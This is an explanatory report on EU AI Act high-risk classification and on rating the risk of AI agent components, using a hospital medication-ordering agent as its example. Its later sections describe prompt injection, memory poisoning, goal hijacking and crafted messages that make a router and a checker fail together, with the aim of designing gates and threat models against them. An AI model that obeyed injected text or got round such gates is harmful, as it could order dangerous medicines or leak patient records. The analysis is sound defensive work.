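High-risk is a legal class. Companies that provide high-risk systems have to manage risks, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. The class has no levels, so a provider can't argue for a milder version as a carmaker might argue for ASIL B instead of D. A component's modest role reduces these duties only if it takes the component out of the class altogether.

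Article 6 of the Act sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. One covers AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, and the other sensitive uses such as recruitment and lending. The European Commission explained how it interprets both in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May 2026. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

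The Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk systems were still a draft in September, when the software industry association BSA criticized them in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026). The Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor. Until it does, providers should treat the draft as the Commission's present view and expect details to change.

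The high-risk rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for products, partly because technical standards were late. Only one standard had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its author keeps up to date.

### Safety components of products

An AI system qualifies as high-risk under the product route if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and EU product law requires an outside assessment of that product.

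The same 2026 regulation amended the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies in either of two ways:

- **Purpose:** its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property.
- **Failure:** its failure or malfunction "endangers the health and safety of persons or property".

Under a new Article 6(1a), AI is not a safety component if it serves only the non-safety aspects of tasks such as assisting users, optimising performance or checking quality. Under Article 6(1b), however, it is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. A provider who argues that a component "only optimises" therefore still has to address whether its failure would create that danger.

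The European Commission illustrates this with AI that adjusts combustion in a household gas appliance to save energy. Although saving energy is not a safety function, the AI is a safety component if the appliance's design means that a fault in the AI could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. AI that only schedules the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because the worst result would be a cold house or a higher bill. The Commission wrote this before the amendment, but Article 6(1b) keeps the failure test, so both classifications should stay the same.

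The two tests need different evidence. Providers show a component's purpose with the instructions and sales material they write. For the failure test, the Commission looks at the system's architecture, its failure modes and their effects, so a provider could reuse a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Wrong outputs, late outputs and gradual drift all count as failures. The danger must be more than theoretical, and a purely financial loss is not enough.

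A component that only sorts can be a safety component too. The European Commission counts detecting a need for maintenance as a safety function if missing it could physically harm someone. Software that decides which lift cables engineers inspect first would probably qualify, while software that schedules the cleaning of lift cabins would not. Many maintenance tools do both kinds of work. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) asks for a clearer distinction between them in its response to the Commission's draft guidelines, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

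It is less clear how much an outside safeguard should count. Suppose the gas appliance also has a mechanical device that cuts off the gas before carbon monoxide can build up. On the military scale, a sufficiently independent device could lower the AI's control category. Under the Act, the manufacturer could argue that a fault in the AI no longer endangers anyone, but the draft does not specify how dependable the device would have to be. DIHK wants the Commission to count redundancy, fallbacks and independent safety layers when it applies the failure test to critical infrastructure. That would bring the law closer to engineering practice, provided companies had to prove the safeguards worked.

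The amendment also leaves unclear how to treat a component that endangers only property, because the definition covers danger to property but Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. An optimiser whose failure could flood an empty warehouse but hurt nobody seems to be a safety component under the definition but not under Article 6(1a).

Some product laws let manufacturers assess a product themselves, instead of getting an outside assessment, if they follow official standards. The European Commission holds that this choice of procedure does not change the AI's class. However, Article 6(1c), also new, excludes products that need an outside assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

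The risk class has fewer direct consequences for some products. The 2026 regulation moved machinery into the group of products whose sector rules must incorporate the Act's requirements, so machine builders will find most of their duties in the Machinery Regulation.

The exemptions for minor tasks don't apply on the product route. Stroke triage software that only reorders a radiologist's list would be class IIb under the EU's medical guidance, and therefore high-risk. Its provider can't avoid that classification by arguing that ranking is a preparatory task. If a future version of Rule 11 moved a program down to class I, the program would generally also stop being high-risk under the AI Act on this route. The dispute over the wording of the device rules therefore affects duties under both those rules and the AI Act.

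### Sensitive uses and their four exemptions

The other route covers uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software and some credit scoring as examples.

The provider's stated purpose decides whether a system falls within a listed use, but a disclaimer is not enough to exclude a use. The European Commission would ignore terms of service that exclude recruitment if the provider's examples showed recruiters how to use the product. For a general-purpose system, it would also treat foreseeable high-risk uses as intended unless the provider clearly and consistently ruled them out. BSA objects that this would judge a system by its capability instead of its purpose,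 since a general-purpose system can do almost anything.

A system within a listed use is high-risk unless it qualifies for one of the four exemptions in Article 6(3). The examples below come from the Commission's draft.

| Exemption | What may qualify | What goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents as more or less useful to the assessor |
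| Improving work that a person has finished | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Offering a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Finding inconsistencies in a teacher's grading | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions that apply to a kind of benefit | Recommending what to do in a particular case |

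A system needs to meet only one of the exemptions, and providers judge for themselves whether it does. They must document this assessment before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. The European Commission reads the exemptions narrowly because they remove protection for people's fundamental rights.

The third exemption gives AI the largest role, because its output may lead a person to reopen a decision. But the person must have finished the first assessment without the AI, and must then review the case again, including the original evidence. This exemption would not cover AI that learned the criteria behind past decisions and proposed a new result.

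### Why a score is not a procedural task

The draft's most important statement for rankers is that scoring or ranking input data is not a narrow procedural task. The European Commission reasons that a score or rank contains a value judgement and is likely to affect the assessment more broadly than filing does. In its immigration example, a tool can scan visa documents, put them into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates without losing the exemption, but it loses the exemption if it hides documents, ranks them by merit or comments on the applicant's credibility.

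The Home Office's old streaming tool would not have counted as procedural if EU law had applied to it, because it colour-coded visa applications for risk, which is a judgement about the applicant. Sorting the applications by type would have been procedural.

European banks have criticised the rule through the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME). AFME's *Stakeholder Consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) argues that the form of an output should not matter and that sorting by an existing score should stay exempt, because the sorter evaluates nothing. This argument is fair for a tool that sorts files by date but less convincing for one that sorts applicants by credit score, because a sorting fault would harm the applicant ranked last as much as a fault in the score would.

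The Act also applies only to AI, which it defines as a system that infers how to produce its outputs. AFME points out that one of the draft's examples, a calculator that takes a weighted average of grades, infers nothing and may not be AI. A fixed list of questions like the Home Office's might also fall outside the definition. A company could therefore avoid the Act by replacing a learned ranker with a simple formula, even if recruiters still never read the lowest-ranked CVs.

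### The bar on profiling

A system in a listed use can't qualify for any of the four exemptions if it profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, and the European Commission divides that definition into three elements: the processing is automated, it uses personal data, and its purpose is to evaluate something personal about someone. Predicting a person's health, reliability or performance at work would count. Grouping people by age or height does not necessarily count, because it need not involve any prediction or judgement.

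According to the Commission, customs software that uses routes, payment methods and descriptions of goods to find suspicious containers is not profiling, because it assesses consignments rather than people. But the person profiled need not be the one whose case is being decided. In one of the Commission's examples, software that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions could fit the third exemption, but loses it because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

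Most components that rank people would therefore fail, both because ranking is not procedural and because they profile people. AFME would limit the bar to profiling that materially influences a decision about someone. Its example is predicting whether a customer prefers a phone call or a digital message. Such a prediction is a poor reason to impose the full set of duties, but it would rarely fall within a listed use, so the problem may be smaller than AFME suggests.

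### Material influence

The Act's reason for all four exemptions is that a system in one of these roles does not materially influence a decision. According to its preamble, such a system has no impact on "the substance, and thereby the outcome, of decision-making", whether a person or a machine decides.

The draft is slightly unclear about the status of this test. The European Commission writes that providers need not assess risk separately beyond the four conditions, but also that they must interpret those conditions in light of material influence. In practice, a provider should be able to name the exemption and explain why the output would not change the decision.

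The draft gives two guides: how close the component's task is to the final decision, and whether its output is general or specific to the case. References to the relevant law are general information, while "refuse this application" is a recommendation and plays a decisive role even if an official makes the final choice.

Many routers, including the Home Office's current one, fall between these examples because they recommend nothing but change how closely someone examines the case. The better reading is that a change in scrutiny can be material, because a check can affect the outcome only if someone carries it out. The Commission's wording supports this reading, since it refers at one point to outputs that influence the "examination" of a case as well as the decision.

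An organisation can partly test whether a component influences decisions. Suppose two groups of officials decide the same 200 benefit applications, only one group sees the component's output, and the groups disagree on 30. Officials also differ without the output, so two groups that never saw it might disagree on 24. The direction of the disagreements matters too. If 27 of the 30 applicants did worse with the group that saw the output, while the 24 disagreements between the groups without it split evenly, the component is probably pushing officials towards refusal.

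Such a test would strengthen a provider's file but would not determine the system's legal class, which depends on what the provider intends the system to do. The draft also has no numerical threshold. DIHK calls material influence a vague concept, and BSA warns that it could cover an entire business process. Civil society groups also want more clarity. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe warned that several of the draft's examples could lead to inconsistent decisions, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*.

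### Adding a person does not lower the class

The European Commission rejects the argument that a system is low-risk because a person makes the final decision. A system for shortlisting job applicants has the same purpose whether or not a recruiter reviews the list. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider can't use that oversight to argue that its system isn't high-risk.

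Human involvement can still be evidence of the component's task. If an official has already written a decision and the AI only checks it for contradictions, that order helps show that the AI improves a finished activity. Adding an "approve" button to a system that recommends refusals is not evidence of this.

DIHK wants decision-support tools to stay outside the class when people keep meaningful oversight of them. The engineering schemes are more lenient than the Commission here because they give some credit for a human check that demonstrably works. The Commission's rule will include some systems whose reviewers are excellent, but providers classify a system before they sell it, when they can't know how carefully each customer's staff will review its output. Experiments in which reviewers accepted wrong advice are another reason for caution.

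### Components that influence a decision together

Suppose a provider sells recruitment software in three parts. The first extracts text from CVs, the second counts how many of the employer's criteria each CV meets, and the third sorts the CVs by that number. Together, the parts rank job applicants, but the provider might call extraction a procedural task, counting a preparatory task and sorting mere presentation.

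The European Commission would assess several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, and the exemptions for individual parts would no longer apply. The same rule covers AI agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A part can stay outside the combined system only if it is genuinely separable and does not shape or supply outputs that materially influence the case. The law firm Freshfields describes this as a limited carve-out.

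There is a strong case for the rule, because without it a provider could avoid the Act by dividing a ranker into pieces small enough to look harmless, even though the effect on applicants would be the same. For the same reason, engineers rate a hazard for the whole system before they consider its parts. DIHK thinks the rule is too broad but accepts that preventing circumvention is a legitimate aim.

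The industry mostly objects to how far the rule reaches. AFME warns that it would catch translation tools and software that reads text from scanned documents. This is a good point, because the Act's own preamble lists turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a procedural task. Text from a scanned payslip nearly always feeds into some decision, and if that were enough to lose the exemption, the preamble's example would cover almost nothing.

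The draft's wording on agents is also inconsistent. In one paragraph, the linked actions must jointly serve a high-risk purpose. A later paragraph appears to deny the exemptions to any part of an interconnected system "such as agentic AI systems", with no mention of purpose or influence. Read literally, that paragraph would remove a spelling checker's exemption if the checker were part of an agent. AFME proposes adding the condition that the connected systems materially influence a decision in a listed use.

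AFME's example is a bank's agent that collects documents, extracts facts, notes what is missing, consults internal policies and drafts a credit memo. It does not score the applicant or recommend approval, and a separate model assesses creditworthiness. AFME would leave the agent outside the class. That seems right for retrieving documents but doubtful for drafting the memo, because an official who reads "three missed payments" in the first line and "all since repaid" on the second page may decide differently from one who reads them together. The bank would have to show that the memo left the assessment to the official, and a log of the agent's tool use would not be enough.

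BSA warns that if a small company sells a harmless text extractor and a customer builds it into a CV ranker, the company might become the provider of a high-risk system because of a use it neither controlled nor knew about. BSA argues that Article 25 of the Act already makes the customer responsible, because the customer changed the purpose.

Both sides can be right, because one is mainly concerned with what to assess and the other with who must comply. The final guidelines could class the assembled ranker, including the extractor, as high-risk and put the provider's duties on the company that assembled it. A company would then gain nothing by splitting its own product into three, and the extractor's maker would only have to cooperate as the Act already expects suppliers to.

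### SCHUFA and the score that counts as a decision

The EU's Court of Justice had already considered a similar argument in a case about a single credit score. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the result to lenders. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had produced the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that it only supplied information while its customers made the decisions.

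The case (C-634/21) concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents to it.

In December 2023 the Court ruled that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that people would lose protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, because the lender would owe them an explanation it could not give, while SCHUFA, which could explain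 the score, would not have to do so under these rules.

The Court set no percentage for when a lender "draws strongly" on a score. A lender that refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores may not be relying heavily on the scores, because it may have found the same problems in the applicants' bank statements. Cases where the score and the rest of the file conflict are more informative. If the lender refuses 45 of 50 applicants who have low scores but secure incomes and no debts, it is hard to argue that the score was only one factor among many.

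Under the AI Act, a component's risk class depends on the provider's intended purpose, so a score for judging an individual's creditworthiness is normally high-risk before any bank uses it. Under SCHUFA, the result depends on how much the lender relies on the score, so the same score might be a decision when one lender follows it almost automatically but only information when another gives it little weight.

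The ruling also weakens BSA's general argument that a supplier's duties should not depend on what its customers do, because SCHUFA's duties depended on how lenders used its score. But SCHUFA sold that score for use in lending decisions, unlike the maker of a general text extractor. The ruling therefore supports the Commission's position much more strongly for components built for the decision than for general tools.

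### California and Colorado

US states have no common test, and their wording can lead to different answers for the same component. The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, for significant decisions about matters such as loans, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

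1. know how to interpret and use the output
2. review and analyse the output together with any other relevant information
3. have the authority to make or change the decision.

The rules took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to meet the duties that apply to it.

Colorado's AI act of 2024 has a much lower threshold. It covers AI that makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in making one. A factor is substantial if AI generated it, it assists in making the decision, and it can alter the outcome. Most useful scores would meet this test, even if a careful person reviewed every case.

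Colorado's legislature postponed the act to June 2026, and lawmakers have since worked on a replacement whose test is whether the technology materially influences a decision. A company should check which law is in force when it uses the component.

| Law | When a score or ranking is covered | Can human review take it outside? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider intends it for a listed use and no exemption applies | Not by itself |
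| EU privacy law after SCHUFA | Someone draws strongly on it for a decision with significant effects | Yes, if the reviewer does not lean heavily on the score |
| California | It replaces or substantially replaces a human decision | Yes, if the reviewer meets all three conditions |
| Colorado's 2024 act | It assists in a consequential decision and could alter the outcome | No |

California's test may not be the most lenient for ranking software in practice, although it appears to be. Suppose an employer receives 200 applications, software ranks them, and a recruiter carefully reads the top 20 and ignores the rest. The recruiter is clearly involved in the decisions about those 20. But nobody has analysed the ranking together with other information for the other 180, so the employer has probably rejected them without human involvement. To rely on the human-involvement test for every applicant,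 the employer would need someone to review the 180 as well.

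## Rate the components of an AI agent

Under the European Commission's draft, the linked parts of an agent can count as one high-risk system, but engineers still have to decide how much care each part needs. This is harder than rating the hospital's ranker or calculator, because an agent's parts pass each other text that strangers may have partly written.

### The parts of a scaffold

A scaffold is the software around a language model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of steps. Guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), lists an agent's main components as a model, its instructions, memory, planning, tools and communication protocols, along with controls and logs. Developers often divide the work among parts like these, shown here for a patient who asks the hospital's agent for more blood thinner:

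| Part | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Router | The patient's message | The name of a workflow, such as "repeat prescription" |
| Retriever | A search query | Passages from the patient's record and the hospital's guidelines |
| Memory | Notes from earlier steps and conversations | The notes that seem relevant now |
| Planner | The message, passages and notes | A list of steps |
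| Tool caller | One step | A command to another program, such as an order with a drug and a dose |
| Checker | The command or its result | Approval, a correction or a request to try again |

The result of each command goes back to the planner, which chooses the next step, so a mistake can pass through this loop several times. One language model may do several of these jobs with different instructions.

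Only the tool caller changes anything outside the agent. The developers of the other parts could each argue that their part "only" sorts, searches or plans.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of actions its tools and permissions allow. Autonomy is how freely it can decide what to do, which depends on its instructions and how closely people are involved. An agent that follows a strict procedure but can order any medicine has little autonomy and a large action-space. The action-space determines how severe the harm could be, while autonomy mostly affects how likely the harm is.

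### An attacker chooses the worst input

Analysts begin a hazard analysis with the ways a system can fail, and a threat model with someone who wants it to fail. For the threat model, they then work out what that person can reach and which steps would lead to harm.

Suppose the agent's router makes a dangerous mistake on 1 in 10,000 ordinary messages. If the hospital receives 20,000 messages a month, it would expect two such mistakes a month. But someone who finds a wording that fools the router every time can send it 50 times and cause 50 mistakes. The failure rate is still accurate for honest patients, but it is almost no help in predicting how many mistakes this person will cause.

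An attacker can also create a common-cause failure in parts that seemed independent. The router and the checker may rarely fail on the same message from an honest user, but an attacker can write one message that makes both fail.

Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection. Ordinary software can usually keep commands separate from data, but a language model receives both as text and may obey an instruction in a document it was only supposed to read. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls this "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs". An assessor using FMEA on the retriever would probably list "finds the wrong document" and "finds nothing". A threat model adds "finds a document that somebody wrote to control the planner".

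STRIDE, a threat modelling method that Microsoft engineers developed in the 1990s, treats processes, data stores, data flows and outside actors differently. Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride* argues that AI agents undermine this method because one agent can be all four.

IMDA recommends taint tracing, in which the assessor follows untrusted data through every part of the system. The patient's message reaches the router and the planner directly. If the planner saves notes about the conversation, the message also affects the memory and could influence an order days later.

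Some threat models still estimate likelihood. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) scores likelihood (L) and impact (I) from 1 to 3 and multiplies them:

R = L × I

A result of 1 or 2 is Low risk, 3 or 4 is Medium, and 6 or 9 is High. Likelihood (L) is the weaker of the two factors because it can change even when the agent doesn't. If assessors give a severe attack (impact 3) a likelihood of 1 because nobody has tried it, its risk is 3, or Medium. If someone then publishes a working method and L rises to 3, the risk becomes 9, or High. An assessor rating a part for several years of use should therefore give more weight to impact.

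The hospital needs a hazard analysis as well as a threat model, because an agent can order the wrong medicine even without an attacker.

### What the main schemes rate

OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance, began with a list of threats to agents. The first version, from February 2025, had 15 entries, according to Tech Jack Solutions, and the list now has 17, according to Fidelis Security. In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released a shorter Top 10 for agentic applications:

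1. Goal hijack
2. Tool misuse and exploitation
3. Identity and privilege abuse
4. Supply chain vulnerabilities
5. Unexpected code execution
6. Memory and context poisoning
7. Insecure communication between agents
8. Cascading failures
9. Exploitation of people's trust in agents
10. Rogue agents

These lists help assessors avoid missing a kind of attack, but they don't show how risky each part of a particular agent is. Memory poisoning is sixth on the list, yet memory could be the most dangerous part of one agent and harmless in another whose memory is erased after each conversation.

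OWASP also has an older Top 10 for applications built on language models. Its 2026 edition moved "excessive agency" from sixth place to third, according to the technology news site The Next Web (Constantin, 2026). Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than its task requires.

Huang (2025) introduced MAESTRO for the Cloud Security Alliance in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*. It sorts threats by where they arise, using seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents. The hospital's retriever and memory would probably belong to data operations, and its router, planner and tool caller to agent frameworks. This helps find threats, but it puts a router that can't trigger any action in the same layer as a tool caller that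 can order any drug.

Meta's Rule of Two rates a combination of abilities. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties within a session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

If an agent needs all three in one session, Meta requires supervision through human approval or another reliable check. The hospital's agent has all three, because it reads patients' messages, opens their records and places orders.

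The hospital could divide the work between two sessions. The first would read the message and output only the name of a drug from a fixed list. The second would start without any of the earlier text, take the patient's identity from their login, open the record and prepare the order. An attacker could still choose a drug from the list but could no longer give the second session instructions. If the first session passed on a free-text summary instead, the second would again read untrusted input.

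The rule is quick to apply, and it targets the combinations that make prompt injection most damaging. But Meta warns that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or against excessive privileges. An agent with only B and C satisfies the rule and can still order a fatal dose, so satisfying it does not justify a low rating.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI rates the risk of a use case. The government launched it in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA updated it in June. The factors that affect impact include access to sensitive data, the scope of the agent's actions and whether they are reversible, while those that affect likelihood include autonomy and the complexity of the task. Access to external systems is listed under both, because these systems can feed the agent malicious text and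 the agent can harm them. IMDA gives no formula for combining the factors, so two companies could rate the same agent differently.

### Scoring one vulnerability

OWASP does have a formula, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It released version 0.8 in March 2026, as Huang (2026) announced in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. AIVSS scores one vulnerability in one agent. The assessor starts with the flaw's score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams already use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10, and then adds an "uplift" for the agent's abilities:

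uplift = (10 − C) × (F / 10) × T

AIVSS = (C + uplift) × M

- C is the CVSS version 4.0 score.
- F is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. They are autonomy, tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, lasting memory, changing identities, interaction with other agents, and self-modification.
- T is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The default is 0.97.
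- M is 1 with weak or no mitigation, 0.83 with partial mitigation and 0.67 with strong mitigation.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker sends a message to a customer service agent. The message doesn't harm that agent, but when the agent passes it on, other agents crash or corrupt data. The CVSS score is 7.1. OWASP gives six factors a full point and the other four (tools, memory, identity and self-modification) half a point each, so F is 8:

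uplift = (10 − 7.1) × 0.8 × 0.97 ≈ 2.25

AIVSS = (7.1 + 2.25) × 1 ≈ 9.4

The flaw's rating rises from High to Critical. With partial mitigation, the score would be 7.8 (High), and with strong mitigation, 6.3 (Medium).

The customer service agent in this example only passes on a message, but its score sensibly includes the harm to the systems that receive the message. OWASP tells assessors to consider every system that a compromised agent can reach through its tools, delegated tasks and communication with other agents.

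The ten factors are less convincing because they all have the same weight. Removing the agent's tools would lower F from 8 to 7.5 and the final score only from 9.4 to 9.2. An assessor should also recalculate the CVSS score after removing the tools, because the flaw may no longer reach the same systems. The assessor should do the same after adding a gate that makes an action impossible. If the gate counted only as a "strong mitigation", it would reduce the score by a third at most, a limit that OWASP calls provisional.

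OWASP advises against averaging scores or comparing decimals within a severity band, because the scores rank risks rather than measure them. This is good advice, although the formula itself adds ten rough judgements as if they were measurements.

The rating also depends on the version of the formula. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), an analysis of a payment protocol for agents, uses version 0.5, which averages the CVSS score and the factor total. In one of the architectures it examines, a threat with a CVSS score of 8.9 is rated 6.3, which implies that the factors add up to about 4. Version 0.8 adds an uplift to the CVSS score instead and gives 9.3 for the same inputs, so the change in formula moves the threat from Medium to Critical.

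### Rating a part by its reachable actions

AIVSS, the Rule of Two and Singapore's framework rate a flaw, a session and a use case, so an assessor still needs a way to rate a single part such as the router. One way is to rate it by its reachable actions, the actions that later parts of the system can take because of its output:

1. List every action that the agent's accounts can take, including those nobody intends it to take.
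2. Rate the severity of each action at its worst.
3. Trace which parts could influence each action through their output.
4. Remove an action from a part's list only if a conventional gate between them blocks it.
5. Give the part the highest severity left on its list.

A router with no tools of its own therefore gets the same severity rating as the worst action its output can trigger. Carmakers do something similar when they give a part the ASIL of the requirement it serves.

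Research on agent skills, the packages of instructions and code that people add to agents, gives some support for considering more than the component itself. *SkillVetBench* (2026) scores skills with CVSS and with a second scale for agents. Skills in its "data exposure" and "supply chain" groups scored 1.84 and 2.30 on CVSS, both Low, but the benchmark still classed them as suspicious because of what they could do inside an agent. A language model made the judgements on the second scale, so the result shows that the scales disagree but not how often such skills cause harm.

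Actions can also be more dangerous in combination. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) scores each skill partly on whether other skills would multiply its danger, for example if one reads data and another sends it elsewhere. A retriever that reads medical records and a tool that emails patients may each look harmless, but together they can leak a record. The list in step 1 should therefore include short sequences of actions.

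A **conventional gate** is ordinary software or an access control that blocks an action regardless of what the language model outputs. It must be on every path to the action and must not rely on information that an attacker can write. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) describes a similar design in which one layer proposes an action, another authorises it, and an enforcement point checks the authorisation. To guarantee that every action is authorised, the enforcement point must work correctly on every path, the cryptographic keys must be safe, and the system must carry out exactly the action it checked. Even then, the design can't guarantee that an authorised action is a good one. Goujon presents the design as a concept and reports no measurements.

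A second language model that reviews commands is not a conventional gate, because the text that misled the planner could also mislead the reviewer. An instruction such as "never order medicines" is not a conventional gate either. IMDA likewise prefers access controls to prompts, and advises companies to block a tool instead of telling the agent not to use it.

One of IMDA's case studies describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that sets which employee records the agent can use, limits expense claims and caps the total transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. A manipulated agent therefore could not send out ten times the payroll, which makes the worst action it can take less severe, but it might still approve a false expense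 claim below the limit.

The gate gets the same severity rating as the most severe action it blocks, because people depend on it to prevent that action. It makes sense to give the gate the strictest rating even though it is the simplest part, as in a car.

### A three-part agent

Suppose the hospital builds its agent from a router, a planner and a tool caller, all based on language models. The router picks a workflow, the planner writes the steps, and the tool caller turns each step into a command. The agent can do three things, which the hospital rates on the US military's severity scale:

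- Send a standard leaflet: Negligible
- Book a blood test: Marginal, since an unnecessary test could cause a minor injury
- Order a medicine: Catastrophic, since the wrong drug or dose could kill

The ratings depend on how the hospital limits the agent:

| Arrangement | Router | Planner | Tool caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's account can order any medicine, and orders go straight to the pharmacy | Catastrophic | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
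| The same, but the agent's instructions forbid it to order medicines | Catastrophic | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| Ordinary code lets the planner send the tool caller only two fixed commands, "send leaflet" and "book blood test" | Marginal | Marginal | Catastrophic |
| The ordering system rejects all medicine orders from the agent's account | Marginal | Marginal | Marginal |
| The agent's account can only send leaflets | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

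In the third arrangement, the router and planner get a lower rating because the gate protects the tool caller from anything they write. The tool caller's rating does not fall, because it could still misinterpret a harmless command and its account still has permission to order medicines. Once the hospital removes that unused permission, the tool caller's rating falls too.

If the hospital wants the agent to order some medicines, it could have the ordering system accept only low-risk products from a fixed list, such as moisturisers, up to a set quantity. All three parts could then stay at Marginal, and the agent would still save staff some work.

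An assessor has to list permissions operation by operation, because the program that books blood tests may also let the same account cancel any test. If the agent could cancel an urgent scan, the patient might die of a disease that nobody found in time, and the tool caller would be rated Catastrophic again.

**Reversibility** lowers the severity only if someone notices the mistake and corrects it before it causes harm. The hospital can cancel an order for a blood thinner until the pharmacy fills it, but it can't undo a dose. Holding each order for an hour helps only if a pharmacist checks it during that hour.

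IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, used reversibility to set limits for an agent that sorts and resolves internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by its severity, its reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer |
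| 30% | Repairs to failed connections between programs | Diagnose and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Security changes, production deployments | Nothing |

Dayos sensibly rates the action rather than the model. It classes every action in the first group as reversible, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. That seems too lenient for access requests, because someone who gained access under a false identity could copy confidential files before the next audit, and withdrawing access would not retrieve the copies.

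How well the limits work also depends on how Dayos enforces them. The agent decides how urgent and complex each request is, so it is a router as well as a repairer. Mistaking a security change for a password reset does little damage if the agent's account can't change security settings, but it could lead to an unauthorised change if only the agent's instructions forbid it.

**Approval** by a person can stop a wrong order, but it doesn't reduce the harm the order would do if carried out. It should lower a part's rating only if it meets the conditions for any human review, including a measured catch rate. For an agent, the errors planted to measure that rate should include plausible orders an attacker would choose. The reviewer also needs information the agent did not write. IMDA praises plain-language explanations of proposed commands, such as those in Tencent's coding agent, and they probably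 help reviewers catch unintentional mistakes. But if the same model writes the command and the explanation, injected text could distort both.

An approval step also has to cover every dangerous action. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) evaluates an agent over its whole sequence of actions. It caps the agent's oversight score if "confirmation gating" falls below 80%, and gives the lowest safety score if 20% or more of the agent's actions are unsafe. Those thresholds may be useful for comparing agents, but they are far too lenient for an approval step. If an agent skipped confirmation for one in five medicine orders, an attacker who found out which kind it skipped could get a harmful order through.

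### How errors spread between agents

The same reasoning applies when the parts are agents themselves. IMDA describes three common arrangements, in which agents work in sequence, under a supervising agent, or in a swarm whose members hand tasks to each other. A mistake in one step can grow in later ones. In IMDA's example, an agent invents an inventory figure and other agents then order far too much or too little stock. Straiker, a security vendor, describes a chain in which an attacker changes an agent's goal, the agent misuses a tool, other agents fail as a result, and people miss the problem because they trust the agent's confident output.

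These accounts explain how errors could spread but are weak evidence of how often they do. IMDA gives no rate for its inventory example and writes that researchers are still studying how far groups of agents create new kinds of risk. OWASP's score rises from 7.1 to 9.4 because of factors that assessors assigned to an invented scenario, so the increase does not show that a chain of agents makes a flaw 32% worse.

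A simple calculation shows what a company would need to measure. Suppose each agent in a sequence makes a new mistake in 2% of tasks that reach it without one, and passes on a share k of the mistakes it receives. The error rate after each agent is:

new rate = k × old rate + 2% × (1 − old rate)

| Share of mistakes passed on | After 1 agent | After 3 agents | After 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0% | 5.9% | 9.6% |
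| 90% | 2.0% | 5.3% | 7.9% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 3.4% | 3.7% |

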